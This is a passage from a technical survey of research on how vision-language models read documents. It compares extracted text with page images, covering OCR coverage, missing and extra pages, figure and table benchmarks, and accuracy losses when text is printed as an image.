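| | Mistral OCR, May 2025 version | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| | Mistral OCR, December 2025 version | 61.5% | 55.5% |
| InfographicVQA | Azure Document Intelligence | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| | Mistral OCR, May 2025 version | 35.7% | 36.8% |
| | Mistral OCR, December 2025 version | 32.1% | 34.5% |
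| DUDE | Azure Document Intelligence | 50.5% | 56.2% |
| | Mistral OCR, May 2025 version | 46.8% | 56.2% |
| | Mistral OCR, December 2025 version | 39.1% | 57.9% |

On DocVQA and InfographicVQA, accuracy closely follows extraction quality, so most of the errors arose during extraction. On DocVQA, the newer Mistral version lost 23 points of coverage and 25 points of accuracy.

On multi-page DUDE documents, coverage no longer predicts accuracy. The system with the lowest coverage has the highest accuracy in Benkirane and colleagues' figures, although they write that coverage predicts accuracy there. Yes-or-no answers and calculated values don't have to appear word for word in a document, so a search for the answer string can miss them. The scoring also rewards long replies. In the DUDE runs shown here, almost none of the replies matched the reference exactly.

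A model's score on its own transcripts can be far below its score on the page images, because transcription can lose information that the model is able to see. GPT-5-nano's transcripts of DocVQA pages contained only 44.8% of the answers. The model got 42.5% right from those transcripts and 87.7% right directly from the page images.

### Missing pages and extra pages

A model can also fail because it was given the wrong pages. Xu and colleagues removed one gold page from each of the 358 MMLongBench-Doc questions whose evidence spans several pages, leaving the others in place as parser text and images. Accuracy fell from 39.2% to 18.5% when they removed the gold page a search system had ranked lowest, and to 15.9% when they removed the one ranked highest. In one case, a survey paper names a method, PKG, on the last line of one page and describes it at the top of the next. With either page missing,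 the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

The remaining accuracy means that some questions don't need every page the annotators marked. Sourati and colleagues make the same point about VELD-QA, treating citations to several pages as a record of where the evidence appears, not as proof that each page is necessary.

Extra pages also lowered accuracy, even with all the gold pages present. Adding the three other pages that the search system ranked most relevant lowered it from 54.7% to 48.4%. Of all the questions, 13.3% went from right to wrong and 7.0% from wrong to right, so the outcome changed for about a fifth of them. Adding the three least relevant pages lowered accuracy to 49.4%, with fewer changes in both directions (9.5% lost and 4.2% gained).

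Adding pages can both correct and introduce errors on the same question. A rezoning study gives the residential capacity of Staten Island in a table, and the model misread it as 80000 when it had only the gold page. It gave the correct figure, 435000000, with three neighbouring pages added, was wrong again with thirteen added pages, and was right with eighteen.

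## Adding extracted text to pages the model already sees

Most of the experiments so far withhold an input or swap one format for another. *Found but Not Read*, by Xia and colleagues from the Harbin Institute of Technology, adds an input. A model answers a question from 16 page images, then answers it again from the same images plus text that OCR software has read from them. The text adds no facts that the images lacked, so if the model is right only when it has the text, it failed to use evidence that was already in the images. Xia and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between the two conditions the retrieval-reading gap.

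The procedure has four steps.

1. ColQwen2, a model that searches documents by page image, ranks the pages against the question and passes on the top 16.
2. RapidOCR, an open-source OCR program, reads those pages and groups the lines into blocks.
3. A scoring rule compares the words in each block with the words in the question. It keeps the 16 best matches and cuts each to 300 characters.
4. The model receives the 16 images and the 16 blocks, labelled with their page numbers.

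In a second version, the blocks come from the PDF's text layer. This is a less strict test of whether the model fails to use evidence in the image, because the text layer may contain characters that are too small or blurred to read there. Unless noted otherwise, the model is Qwen3-VL-2B, which has 2 billion parameters.

### FoveDoc-Bench

This comparison works only if the evidence is among the 16 pages, because otherwise a search failure would look like a reading failure. Xia and colleagues therefore built FoveDoc-Bench, a set of 2,346 questions about 1,173 digitally produced documents. Each document has one question about a single passage and one that requires combining two passages from different pages. The documents supply only 16 to 24 pages each, so the search leaves out at most eight. The search found every page containing the evidence for all but two questions.

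The benchmark also records the pages, text blocks and excerpts behind each answer, so researchers can crop the evidence or remove it. But Xia and colleagues generated the questions and answers from text excerpts, so no answer depends on a photograph or the height of a bar in a chart. The questions probably also share words with the passages they came from, which helps the scoring rule find the right blocks. FoveDoc-Bench therefore measures how much extracted text helps when the answer is itself text.

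GPT-5.4 judged the answers, and only fully correct ones counted. Two of the researchers also graded 200 answers to discordant questions by hand and agreed with the judge on 96% of them.

### The gains from text

Given only images, the model correctly answered 35.0% of the single-passage questions and 15.3% of the two-passage questions. Adding OCR text raised these scores to 50.6% and 28.7%, gains of 15.7 and 13.4 points before rounding. Adding the exact text layer instead roughly doubled both gains and raised single-passage accuracy to 69.1%.

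OCR text did worse than the text layer because it was less exact. The OCR blocks contained more characters than the text-layer blocks on 77% of the questions, but only 53% of the evidence excerpts had at least 90% of their wording in a single OCR block. The documents were all clean digital files, so OCR would probably recover even less of the wording from scans.

Xia and colleagues then gave the text layer to six models, using the first 400 questions of each type. Every model improved on both types, by 19 to 36 points for the four Qwen models and by 29 to 61 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Idefics3-8B. The last two use more than 3,000 image tokens for a page of 512 by 512 pixels, so the researchers had to reduce the image detail to fit 16 pages into the input. That probably lowered these models' image-only scores and left more room for the text to improve them.

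The gain from adding extracted text shrinks as Qwen3-VL grows. Between 2 billion parameters and 8 billion, the largest size tested, it fell from 36 to 23 points on single-passage questions and from 28 to 23 on two-passage questions. Other remedies helped less. Extra training raised the 2B model's accuracy by 5 or 6 points and the 4B model's by less than one, and a version of the 4B model that reasons before answering gained at most three points.

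### What the controls rule out

These gains could have explanations other than unused evidence, so Xia and colleagues ran several controls. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, relative to using the 16 page images alone.

| Added to the page images | Single-passage questions | Two-passage questions |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 OCR blocks that best match the question | +16.5 | +14.1 |
| All the OCR text from the 16 pages | +22.1 | +17.9 |
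| Crops of the 16 blocks, with no text | +15.2 | +12.3 |
| Red boxes around the 16 blocks on the page images | −3.0 | +0.5 |
| Text blocks from a different document | −1.7 | +1.9 |

(The gains in the top row differ slightly from the main results because the controls used a more neutral prompt and a different judge. The bottom row covers only the 1,025 and 938 questions that suited a later control.)

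Adding all the text helped even more than adding only the blocks that match the question, so the hint those blocks give the model about where to look doesn't explain the gain.

To test whether the model needs characters rather than pixels, Xia and colleagues cropped the same 16 blocks from the page images and added them as extra pictures at the same pixel density. The crops recovered 92% of the gain from adding text on single-passage questions and 87% on two-passage questions, so most of the gain doesn't depend on having the words as text.

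Drawing red boxes around the blocks recovered none of the gain. Xia and colleagues conclude that the model can read the evidence but cannot find it among 16 dense pages, and that presenting it separately makes it usable. This explanation is incomplete, because a box also shows where a passage is. The model may not treat a red box as a pointer. A crop, unlike a box, also gives the model a second set of image tokens for the same words.

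Extra image tokens can raise accuracy even when they add no detail. *Loud and Clear* (Jo, Jang and Mo, 2026) tested this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger and newer model, on 1,623 questions about scientific papers. When the gold pages were shrunk to a total of about 1,000 image tokens per question, accuracy was 65.7%. Enlarging the shrunken images to 16,000 tokens raised it to 78.3%, though this restored none of the lost detail. In another test, whiting out everything except the evidence on sharp pages at 16,000 tokens made the search much easier without adding tokens, but raised accuracy by only 2.0 points. The sharp pages left less room for improvement, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that extra tokens, as well as easier searching, may explain why the crops helped.

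*Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identified text that models could read but didn't use, without adding anything to the image. Some models cut a picture into tiles, and changing its height by a single pixel can change the number of tiles. MiniCPM-V-4.5 answered 24 with four tiles and 1 with two when asked for a number printed below the name "LOPEZ". Lin and colleagues collected 300 wrong answers from four models that became correct when only this kind of processing changed. They then kept the processing that had caused the error and told the model what to read, naming the field or its location where needed. The model transcribed the target in full in 178 cases (59.3%). Because the researchers selected errors that a processing change could fix, the percentage doesn't show how often unused text causes wrong answers.

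Adding text from a different document tests whether any text would help, for instance by changing how the model approaches the task. It made no detectable difference, so the text has to come from the right document to help.

In the last control, Xia and colleagues replaced the gold pages with pages that the search had ranked below 16th, so the model always received 16 pages. The added text came from the same 16 pages, so this removed the evidence from the text too. The gain from adding text fell from 14.9 points to 4.3 on single-passage questions. On two-passage questions, it was 12.5 points with both gold pages, 6.6 with one and 3.0 with neither. About three quarters of the gain therefore depends on the gold pages.

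Some of the remaining gain is leakage. A number from the missing page may also appear in the abstract or a page header, and the added text still contained the answer string for 12.4% of the single-passage questions and 4.8% of the two-passage questions. Excluding these questions reduced the remaining gain to 2.8 points on both types. Text from a different document again added nothing, so Xia and colleagues attribute the 2.8 points to useful context elsewhere in the same document. But their search for leaks finds only exact matches, so the 2.8 points may still include some leakage from answers worded differently.

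### Opposite effects that cancel out

Xia and colleagues repeated the test with the same 2B model on MMLongBench-Doc, where much of the evidence is visual. Of the 838 questions with an answer and marked gold pages, the model got 184 (22.0%) right from images alone and 187 (22.3%) right from images plus extracted text.

This small gain includes two larger changes in opposite directions. Adding text raised accuracy by 8.5 points on questions whose only evidence is running text and lowered it by 4.6 points on questions whose only evidence is a chart or figure. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects is 4.6 to 21.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Readers can calculate the number of answers behind each change from the published percentages.

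| Evidence | Questions | Change in correct answers | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running text only | 129 | +11 | +8.5 |
| Chart or figure only | 285 | −13 | −4.6 |
| All other questions | 424 | +5 | +1.2 |
| Total | 838 | +3 | +0.4 |

The overall change is the average of the three groups, weighted by the number of questions in each:

(129 × 8.5 − 285 × 4.6 + 424 × 1.2) ÷ 838 ≈ 0.4

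A different mix of questions would change the total even if the model behaved the same way. If a benchmark contains only the first two kinds of question, and a share *s* of them depends on running text, the overall change is 8.5*s* − 4.6(1 − *s*).

| Share of running-text questions | Overall change from adding text (points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | −3.3 |
| 31% (the actual mix of these two groups) | −0.5 |
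| 35% | 0 |
| 50% | +2.0 |
| 80% | +5.9 |
| 100% | +8.5 |

The same paper could therefore have reported that adding text helps, hurts or makes no difference, depending on which questions the benchmark's designers wrote. Readers can also easily mistake an average effect near zero for a sign that the model ignores the text.

The mix of questions doesn't fully explain the contrast with FoveDoc-Bench, since the gain from adding text on MMLongBench-Doc would be only 8.5 points even if every question were a text question. Retrieval was also worse there, with documents of up to 468 pages. The 16 retrieved pages included all the gold pages for 706 of the 838 questions. Adding text produced 11 more correct answers on those questions and eight fewer on the other 132, although that loss could be due to chance (p = 0.099).

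Xia and colleagues attribute the loss on charts to flat text, which discards a chart's structure. But the model still had the chart image, so missing structure can't be the full explanation. The text must also have led the model to make less use of the image. The loss is 13 answers from a very small model, so the result needs to be confirmed with larger models.

On the 244 unanswerable questions, adding text raised the score from 4.1% to 9.0% because the model declined to answer slightly more often. It almost never declined with or without the text, so this result is weak evidence about models that refuse readily.

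### The same test on larger and newer models

Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MMLongBench-Doc, using only the gold pages and the parser's full text of them instead of 16 short blocks. Adding text to the images raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on every type of evidence, though by only about two points on charts.

Model size doesn't explain why Xia and colleagues found almost no overall gain on this benchmark, because the model they used, Qwen3-VL-2B, gained 6.4 points with Xu and colleagues' inputs. A model given 16 pages instead of one to three has more to search, and cutting the text into short blocks may separate a number from its label. Neither team varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear which matters more.

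Other recent open models also gained from added text. MiniCPM-V-4.5 went from 53.3% with images to 60.1% with both inputs, and GLM-4.6V-Flash from 30.9% to 42.7%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the PDF's own text layer worked nearly as well as parser text. The model scored 51.6% with page images and the text layer, and 52.5% with images and parser text, which used 40% more tokens. In Xu and colleagues' set-up, adding parser text to images increased the 8B model's input processing time only from 22.7 to 24.2 seconds.

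Whether adding text helps a commercial model depends on the provider. On the gold pages of ServiceNow's knowledge base, Pottanigari and colleagues found that the GPT-5.4 models did better with extracted text added to the images and the Gemini 3.1 models didn't. The published disagreement rates show roughly what share of questions each model got right only with the added text, and what share it got right only without it.

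| Model and test | Wrong with images, right with both | Right with images, wrong with both |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, knowledge base | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, knowledge base | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, knowledge base | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, knowledge base | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole MMLongBench-Doc documents | 4.7% | 11.4% |

Flash-Lite's accuracy changed by only half a point on the knowledge base, but the outcome changed on more than a tenth of the questions. Some of these changes are probably random variation between runs. The difference in the last row is less likely to be noise, because losses outnumber gains by more than two to one.

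Jo and colleagues kept the gold pages sharp, at 16,000 image tokens, and added OCR text from the regions that contained the evidence. Accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.1% on the questions about scientific papers, and from 55.2% to 55.9% on ViDoRe-v3, a set of 1,488 questions about professional documents. These gains are small even though the researchers chose the regions using the benchmark's own annotations, which a deployed system wouldn't have. Raising the number of image tokens from 1,000 to 32,000, without adding text, had improved accuracy on the scientific papers by 15.2 points. Larger page images therefore let a model use much of the evidence it misses on small ones.

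Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, shows that the benefit of text depends strongly on resolution. Using the gold pages of MMLongBench-Doc, Shi compared Qwen3-VL-8B's answers from the page images with its answers from its own transcript of them. The transcript replaced the images instead of being added to them, and the comparison covers only questions whose evidence the model had transcribed. The table gives the transcript's lead in points, with negative numbers where the images did better.

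| Evidence | 144 dots per inch | 72 dots per inch | 48 dots per inch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running text | 0.0 | +7.2 | +25.8 |
| Table | −3.0 | +4.9 | +12.0 |
| Chart | −10.9 | +4.0 | +16.1 |
| Picture | −14.8 | −5.4 | −8.3 |

The transcript had no advantage on any type of evidence at 144 dots per inch, the resolution Ma and colleagues used for MMLongBench-Doc, but at 48 dots per inch it helped on every type except pictures. Xia and colleagues give their token counts for pages of 512 by 512 pixels, which is about 47 dots per inch along the height of a letter page. If their Qwen models received pages of that size, the gains on FoveDoc-Bench come from the range of resolutions where text helps most, and they might have been smaller with sharper images.

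The newest commercial models appear to use more of the available evidence. On 90 questions about short passages printed as images, Shi found that GPT-6.1 scored 3.6 points higher when it answered from its own transcript than from the image, while Gemini 4 scored 2.3 points lower. With so few questions, neither difference is distinguishable from zero. But text still helped Gemini 4 when the images were low-resolution. Shi shrank long documents until the letters were about six pixels high, then had Qwen3-VL-8B transcribe enlarged copies of the most relevant pages. Adding these transcripts to the shrunken pages raised Gemini 4's accuracy from 75.7% to 82.3% on 600 questions (95% confidence interval for the gain, 3.5 to 9.8 points). GPT-6.1's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 55.0%, but on only 60 questions, too few to show whether the text helped.

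## A scientific figure on its own, inside its paper, and left out

Scientific papers usually repeat a figure's main result in the caption, the results section or the abstract, so a question about a figure may be answerable without it. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a set of biology research tasks from the company Edison Scientific, includes 101 questions about figures and 100 about tables that are meant to have no such second source. The biologists hired to write them, who had a PhD or were working towards one, had to make sure that neither the paper's main text nor any other publication gave the answer. Reviewers checked each question for this over several rounds, but Laurent and colleagues don't report testing whether a model could answer from the main text.

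Each figure or table question in *LABBench2* comes in three versions. The model receives the figure or table as an image, the whole paper as a PDF, or nothing, and in the last case must find the paper itself. The original LAB-Bench of 2024 used only images and multiple-choice questions, while the new questions are open-ended. Laurent (2026) explains in the benchmark's announcement that supplying the material directly shows how much of a low score comes from failing to find it.

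### Scores on the three versions

Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard, last updated in March 2026, gives the best score on each version.

| What the model receives | Figures (101 questions) | Tables (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Image of the figure or table | 66.3% (GPT-5.2) | 95.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Whole paper as a PDF | 64.4% (GPT-5.2) | 88.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Nothing | 42.6% (GPT-5.2) | 70.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

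Tables are much easier than figures in every version. For figures, accuracy drops sharply when the model has to find the paper, while putting the figure inside its paper seems to lower accuracy hardly at all. But 101 questions are too few to measure a small drop. The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.663 × 0.337/101), or 4.7 percentage points. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the gap between them would be 6.7 points. The observed gap is 1.9 points, so the data are compatible with anything from the PDF being about 15 points worse than the image to it being 11 points better.

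Comparing the answers question by question usually reduces this uncertainty, but it couldn't make a gap of 67 to 65 correct answers significant. Even if the model got the same 65 questions right both times and two more with the image alone, which is the most lopsided case, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.5. The 22-question drop from the PDF to no paper is about three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

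These scores can vary between runs of the same model on the same input. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* page, part of a UK government collection of AI evaluations, reports that GPT-5.2 without tools answered 52.5% of the figure-image questions in June 2026, against 56.4% in Laurent and colleagues' original run. The difference is four questions, twice the gap between image and PDF.

The 56.4% also suggests that the leading 66.3% comes from a run with tools. Edison Scientific tested each model both without tools and with web search, code execution and a high reasoning setting. A model that can search the web could look up the paper a figure came from, which would reduce the difference between the image and PDF versions.

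The best table scores come from three different models, so the column isn't an ablation of any one of them. Edison Scientific's *TableQA2 (pdf)* page allows a fairer comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.0% on table images, 75.0% with the PDF and no tools, and 85.0% with the PDF and tools. It therefore scored at least ten points lower when it had to find the table in its paper and read it than when it was given the table alone.

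The same page reports results for models given the whole paper as a PDF, without tools. Gemini 3 Pro used about 9,500 tokens per question and scored 88.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 used about 168,000 and scored 81.0%. Each provider decides how to turn an uploaded PDF into text and images, so the models probably received very different inputs.

Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page dates the last LABBench2 update to March 2026, before GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 were released. Some higher scores for newer models come from the original test. LLM Stats' *FigQA* page lists Claude Mythos Preview at 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 78.3%, but that test's questions are multiple choice and always come with the figure, so the scores don't measure whether a model can find a figure in a paper.

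### The missing condition

LABBench2 has no version that gives the model the paper without its figures. Such a version would test the writers' rule directly. Suppose a model scores 64% with the whole paper. If it scored 10% without the figures, the rule would have worked, and most of the correct answers would depend on the figures. If it scored 45%, the figures would account for at most 19 points, and the other correct answers would come from the text, guesses or memory.

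Models may answer some of these questions from memory. Because one version requires the model to find the paper, every question has to contain enough detail to identify it, and that detail could prompt a model to recall a paper it saw in training. Running that version without web search is effectively a blind baseline. Comparing the runs with and without search would show how much a model gets from the text and how much from the question alone.

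Researchers who leave out a figure would have to decide whether to remove its caption too, since captions often state a result. They would also have to choose between removing only that figure and removing every figure, because another panel may show the same data. They should count refusals separately, because a question may mention the missing figure.

*SPIQA* (Pramanick, Chellappa and Venugopalan, 2024), an earlier benchmark, made a similar comparison and left the same gap. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote questions about figures and tables in computer science papers, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand from a test set of 666. Models answered from all of a paper's figures and tables with their captions, or from the full paper. In a third condition, they received only the figures and tables and had to choose the relevant one before answering. *SPIQA* scored each answer by asking GPT-4o whether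 it matched the reference and taking the probability GPT-4o gave to "yes" rather than "no".

| Score on the 666 questions | Figures and tables | Full paper | Figures and tables, choosing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4 Vision | 56.7 | 62.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.5 | 61.8 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54.2 | 58.1 | 56.6 |

The full text helped all four models in SPIQA, whereas the full paper didn't improve GPT-5.2's score in LABBench2. In SPIQA the model already has to search through every figure in the paper, so the text adds information without adding figures. But in LABBench2 the model starts with the right figure, and only has to search when it gets the PDF.

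Three of the four models did at least as well when they chose a figure first as when they had the full text. The text may therefore help partly by leading models to the right figure, although the prompt that had them choose a figure also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Removing the captions lowered GPT-4o's score by about two points, roughly as much as adding the full text had raised it. Pramanick and colleagues didn't test models on the text without the figures, so their results can't show how many questions needed a figure either.

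### Page text against page images in research papers

Shorten, Skaburskas and colleagues at Weaviate, a search database company, come closer to leaving the figures out in *IRPAPERS* (2026), because one of their inputs is text alone. Their collection has 3,230 pages from 166 papers about information retrieval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 180 questions, one for each page of 19 of the papers, excluding reference lists. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 transcribed every page from its image, then answered the questions from either the transcripts or the images.

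| What GPT-4.1 received | Transcript | Page image |
|---|---|---|
| The gold page | 74% | 68% |
| The best-ranked page other than the gold page | 39% | 12% |
| The top search result | 62% | 40% |
| The top five search results | 82% | 71% |

With only the question, the model scored 16%. The six-point lead for text on the gold page is about 11 questions and could be chance, since its standard error is nearly five points if the runs were independent. The 11-point lead with five pages is less likely to be chance. Text search and image search each found the gold page among their top five results for 78% of the questions, so better searching doesn't explain that lead.

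Two results suggest that the label "gold page" is too narrow. GPT-4.1 answered 39% of the questions when given the transcript of a different page, and it did better with five search results than with the gold page alone. Shorten and colleagues read the 39% as a sign that most questions need the right page, but it also means that many don't, probably because papers in one field describe the same methods.

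Most of these questions ask for details stated in prose, such as which language model a method uses. To test figures separately, Shorten and colleagues collected 63 charts, diagrams and other visuals from the 19 papers. They asked a language model to write questions about these visuals that could not be answered from the transcript, and it wrote 30. GPT-4.1 answered 67% of them from the transcript (about 20 questions) and 53% from the image (about 16).

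The four-question difference is too small to rank the inputs. The 20 correct answers from text are more informative, because a language model had judged all of those questions impossible without the picture. Asking for figure-only questions didn't produce them. Shorten and colleagues conclude that most figures are either described in the prose or easily written out as text. But their "text" came from a model that could see the figures, so it may contain values or labels read from them. The 67% might have been lower with the PDF's text layer.

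Transcription did work poorly for one visual, a t-SNE plot. This is a scatter plot that places similar items close together, so its meaning lies in the positions and shapes of the clusters. On ten questions about the plot, GPT-4.1 scored 70% with the image and 30% with the transcript. A sample this small is only an illustration, but it fits the idea that text is weakest when the information depends on position.

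Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage for text in *RPC-Bench*. They built the questions from peer reviews of computer science papers and the authors' replies, and people checked the test questions against the final versions of the papers. The test set has 2,787 questions about 200 papers, and roughly three quarters are open-ended. Two language models grade each open-ended answer for correctness and completeness, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two grades, from 0 to 100.

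| | Parsed text | Page images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.4 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.5 | 53.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.8 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.5 | 54.3 |

With about 2,100 open-ended questions, gaps of this size are unlikely to be chance. But the text input covered the whole paper, extracted with MinerU and cut only if it exceeded the model's limit, while the image input covered only the first 15 pages. Reviewers often ask for clarifications and extra experiments, and authors often put these in an appendix, so these questions are especially sensitive to missing later pages.

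One question is about what happens when a method runs without a weight threshold. Given the text, GPT-5 answered that the average score fell from 34.7 to 33.5 and named the three tasks whose scores fell most. Given the images, it answered that the paper doesn't study a weight threshold. A model that had never received the page would answer the same way, but Chen and colleagues don't say where in the paper the result appears. They attribute the gap to information lost when a model compresses page images. A run with the text of only the first 15 pages would separate the effect of compression from that of the missing pages, but they didn't include one.

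### Rejecting questions that the text can answer

Ordoumpozanis and Papakostas (2026), in *CLEAR*, check each question by trying to answer it without the figures. They converted the PDFs of 30 open-access papers from five fields into Markdown, replacing each figure with a short description written by Qwen3.5-4B, a small vision-language model. Two AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 then built the questions.

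1. The first agent reads a figure's description and looks for the same information in the rest of the paper. If the information is there, the agent drops it.
2. Otherwise, the agent writes a question that needs two facts from two different figures or tables.
3. The second agent tries to answer the question from the text alone, with the figure descriptions left out. If it succeeds, it rejects the question.
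4. A person checks the questions that remain.

This process produced only 19 questions. The third step is the condition missing from LABBench2, but here it is used to filter questions, so its result isn't reported as a score. Because of this filter, text alone scores close to zero on the final set, at least for the model that did the checking.

Filtering out questions that the text alone can answer makes figures look more important than they are in ordinary use. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions about figures with the whole paper and 50 without the figures. Removing the figures costs 40 points. The filter deletes the 50 questions answered without figures. Of the 50 left, the model answers 40 with the whole paper and none without the figures, so removing the figures now costs 80 points. The 40-point drop covers all the questions readers ask about figures, while the 80-point drop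 covers only those that can't be answered without one. Ordoumpozanis and Papakostas don't report how many questions they rejected, which is needed to convert between the two measures. Zhang's marks for MMLongBench-Doc suggest the rejected share can be large, since the text layer could answer about half of the chart and figure questions there.

Ordoumpozanis and Papakostas used the 19 questions to compare the original PDF with the Markdown file, which describes the figures in words. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and ran each set-up three times. The Markdown did better in four of six matched comparisons and cost 1.6 to 18.1 times less per answer. Qwen 3.8 Flash gained the most, rising from 43 to 50 correct answers out of 57 (75.4% to 87.7%). Those 57 answers are three attempts at each of the 19 questions, so the gain could come from as few as three questions.

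The way the questions were built also favors the Markdown. The first agent worked from Qwen3.5-4B's descriptions, so a detail missing from them could never become a question, and the Markdown file gave the models those same descriptions. The Claude models could also open a figure's original image when they worked from the Markdown, but not in the PDF set-ups.

Nine of the 19 questions ask for a number printed in the figure, and the models answered them correctly in every set-up. The difficult questions involved unlabeled plots, where a model has to estimate a value from a curve or a band. Two questions got wrong answers only with the PDF, because the models misjudged such a plot. Two others got wrong answers only with the Markdown, because Qwen3.5-4B had written down the wrong value. In one case it had read the top of a stacked chart instead of the height of a single band.

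The Claude models had instructions to read the text first and open an image only if the text lacked the value. Of their 342 answers from the Markdown, they opened an image for 58 and got 56 of those right. Without opening an image, they got 258 right and 26 wrong. A wrong value in a description looks complete, so a model following the instruction has no reason to check it. Under the same instruction, the six set-ups opened images for between 0% and 57.9% of answers, and those that did so more often scored higher.

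## Plain text printed as an image

A figure can hold information that the surrounding text lacks, so comparing figures with text changes both the information a model receives and its form. Researchers can separate the two by giving a model the same text-only passage or problem once as characters and once as an image of those characters. In this fixed-content comparison, any difference in performance comes from how the model handles text in an image. The model may misread the characters, or read them correctly but use them less well.

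### ReadBench

*ReadBench* (Clavié and Brand, 2025) converted parts of five text benchmarks into images. MMLU-Redux, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond contain multiple-choice questions, from general knowledge to graduate-level science. BABILong contains questions about simple facts scattered through long inputs, and the four parts taken from LongBench contain questions about long passages. The passages ran to at most 8,000 tokens, which filled about 12 pages on average. Clavié and Brand printed them in 12-point Arial on A4 pages at 92.9 pixels per inch, roughly the density of a computer screen, and left the questions as text. They sampled up to 35 questions from each subset and averaged three runs.

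| Change in score from text to images (%) | MMLU-Redux | BABILong, one page | All inputs of 2–3 pages | All inputs of 8 or more pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.9 | −8.6 | −30.6 | −20.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.6 | −7.1 | −26.9 | −23.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | −7.9 | −8.6 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2.5 | −12.9 | −12.0 | −8.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.8 | −11.6 | −11.5 | −5.7 |
| Pixtral 12B | −4.7 | −2.5 | −4.1 | −17.4 |
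| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | −5.9 | −6.4 | −7.4 | −15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −3.0 | −5.5 | −1.7 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | −2.6 | −9.8 | −7.0 | −16.5 |

The nine models lost an average of 4.4% on inputs of up to one page and 14.1% on inputs of eight pages or more. The loss on short inputs is small partly because only the answer options were turned into an image in the multiple-choice tests, so the models had very little to read. Most models lost more than 5% on even a single page of BABILong. The four open models at the bottom of the table did worst on the longest inputs, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost no more on eight pages than on one.

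Blur doesn't explain the loss, at least for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores hardly changed between 72 and 300 pixels per inch. The extra length that image tokens add doesn't explain it either. In *TokenSwap* (2026), adding blank white images to a text prompt changed accuracy by at most one point.

The questions on which text and images gave different results varied from model to model. Any two models had only 20–35% of these questions in common, and just 3.1% of questions caused problems for more than five models. Clavié and Brand conclude that the problem lies in individual models rather than particular inputs, though some of the differences between models are probably random variation between runs.

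### Misreading a problem or skipping the work

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, tried to separate the two possible causes by testing seven models with text, with an image of the text, and with three variants of the image condition. In the most informative variant, the model answers only from its own transcript of the image, as in Shi's test on document pages. If the transcript restores the score, the model could read the image and failed at a later step.

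The largest gaps appeared on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level math word problems. In a separate run, Sun and colleagues also printed "Please think step-by-step." at the end of the image.

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Text | Image | Own transcript | Image with step-by-step request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 | 87.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 | 70.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 | 73.2 |
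| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 | not tested |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points when the problems became images and regained all of them when it worked from its own transcripts of the images, so it could read the problems. But its replies to images were much shorter, averaging 32 characters compared with 617 for text. In one problem, a hiker on a 12-mile trail covers six miles in two hours and wants to average four miles per hour overall. Given the text, the model worked out that one hour remained for the other six miles and answered 6. Given the image, it wrote only "12".

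Sun and colleagues conclude that image input suppresses reasoning. This fits Qwen3-VL-8B well but not InternVL3-8B, which wrote slightly more from images (142 words on average) than from text (131) and still scored 35 points lower with them. Pixtral's low scores have little to do with image input, because it usually skipped the working with text input too. Where the instructions appear can also matter. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when the whole prompt was inside the image and 4.5% when the instructions were given as text beside it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't fully establish the cause. They also found that a rise in calculation errors under image input was no longer significant once they compared matching models and benchmarks.

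### Training a model on its own text reasoning

To restore the missing reasoning, Sun and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output.

1. The model solves GSM8K's training problems from text.
2. The researchers keep the solutions that reach the right answer, about 7,000 of them.
3. They pair each solution with the image of its problem.
4. They train the model to write that solution when it sees the image. Only the language part of the model changes, and the vision encoder stays frozen.

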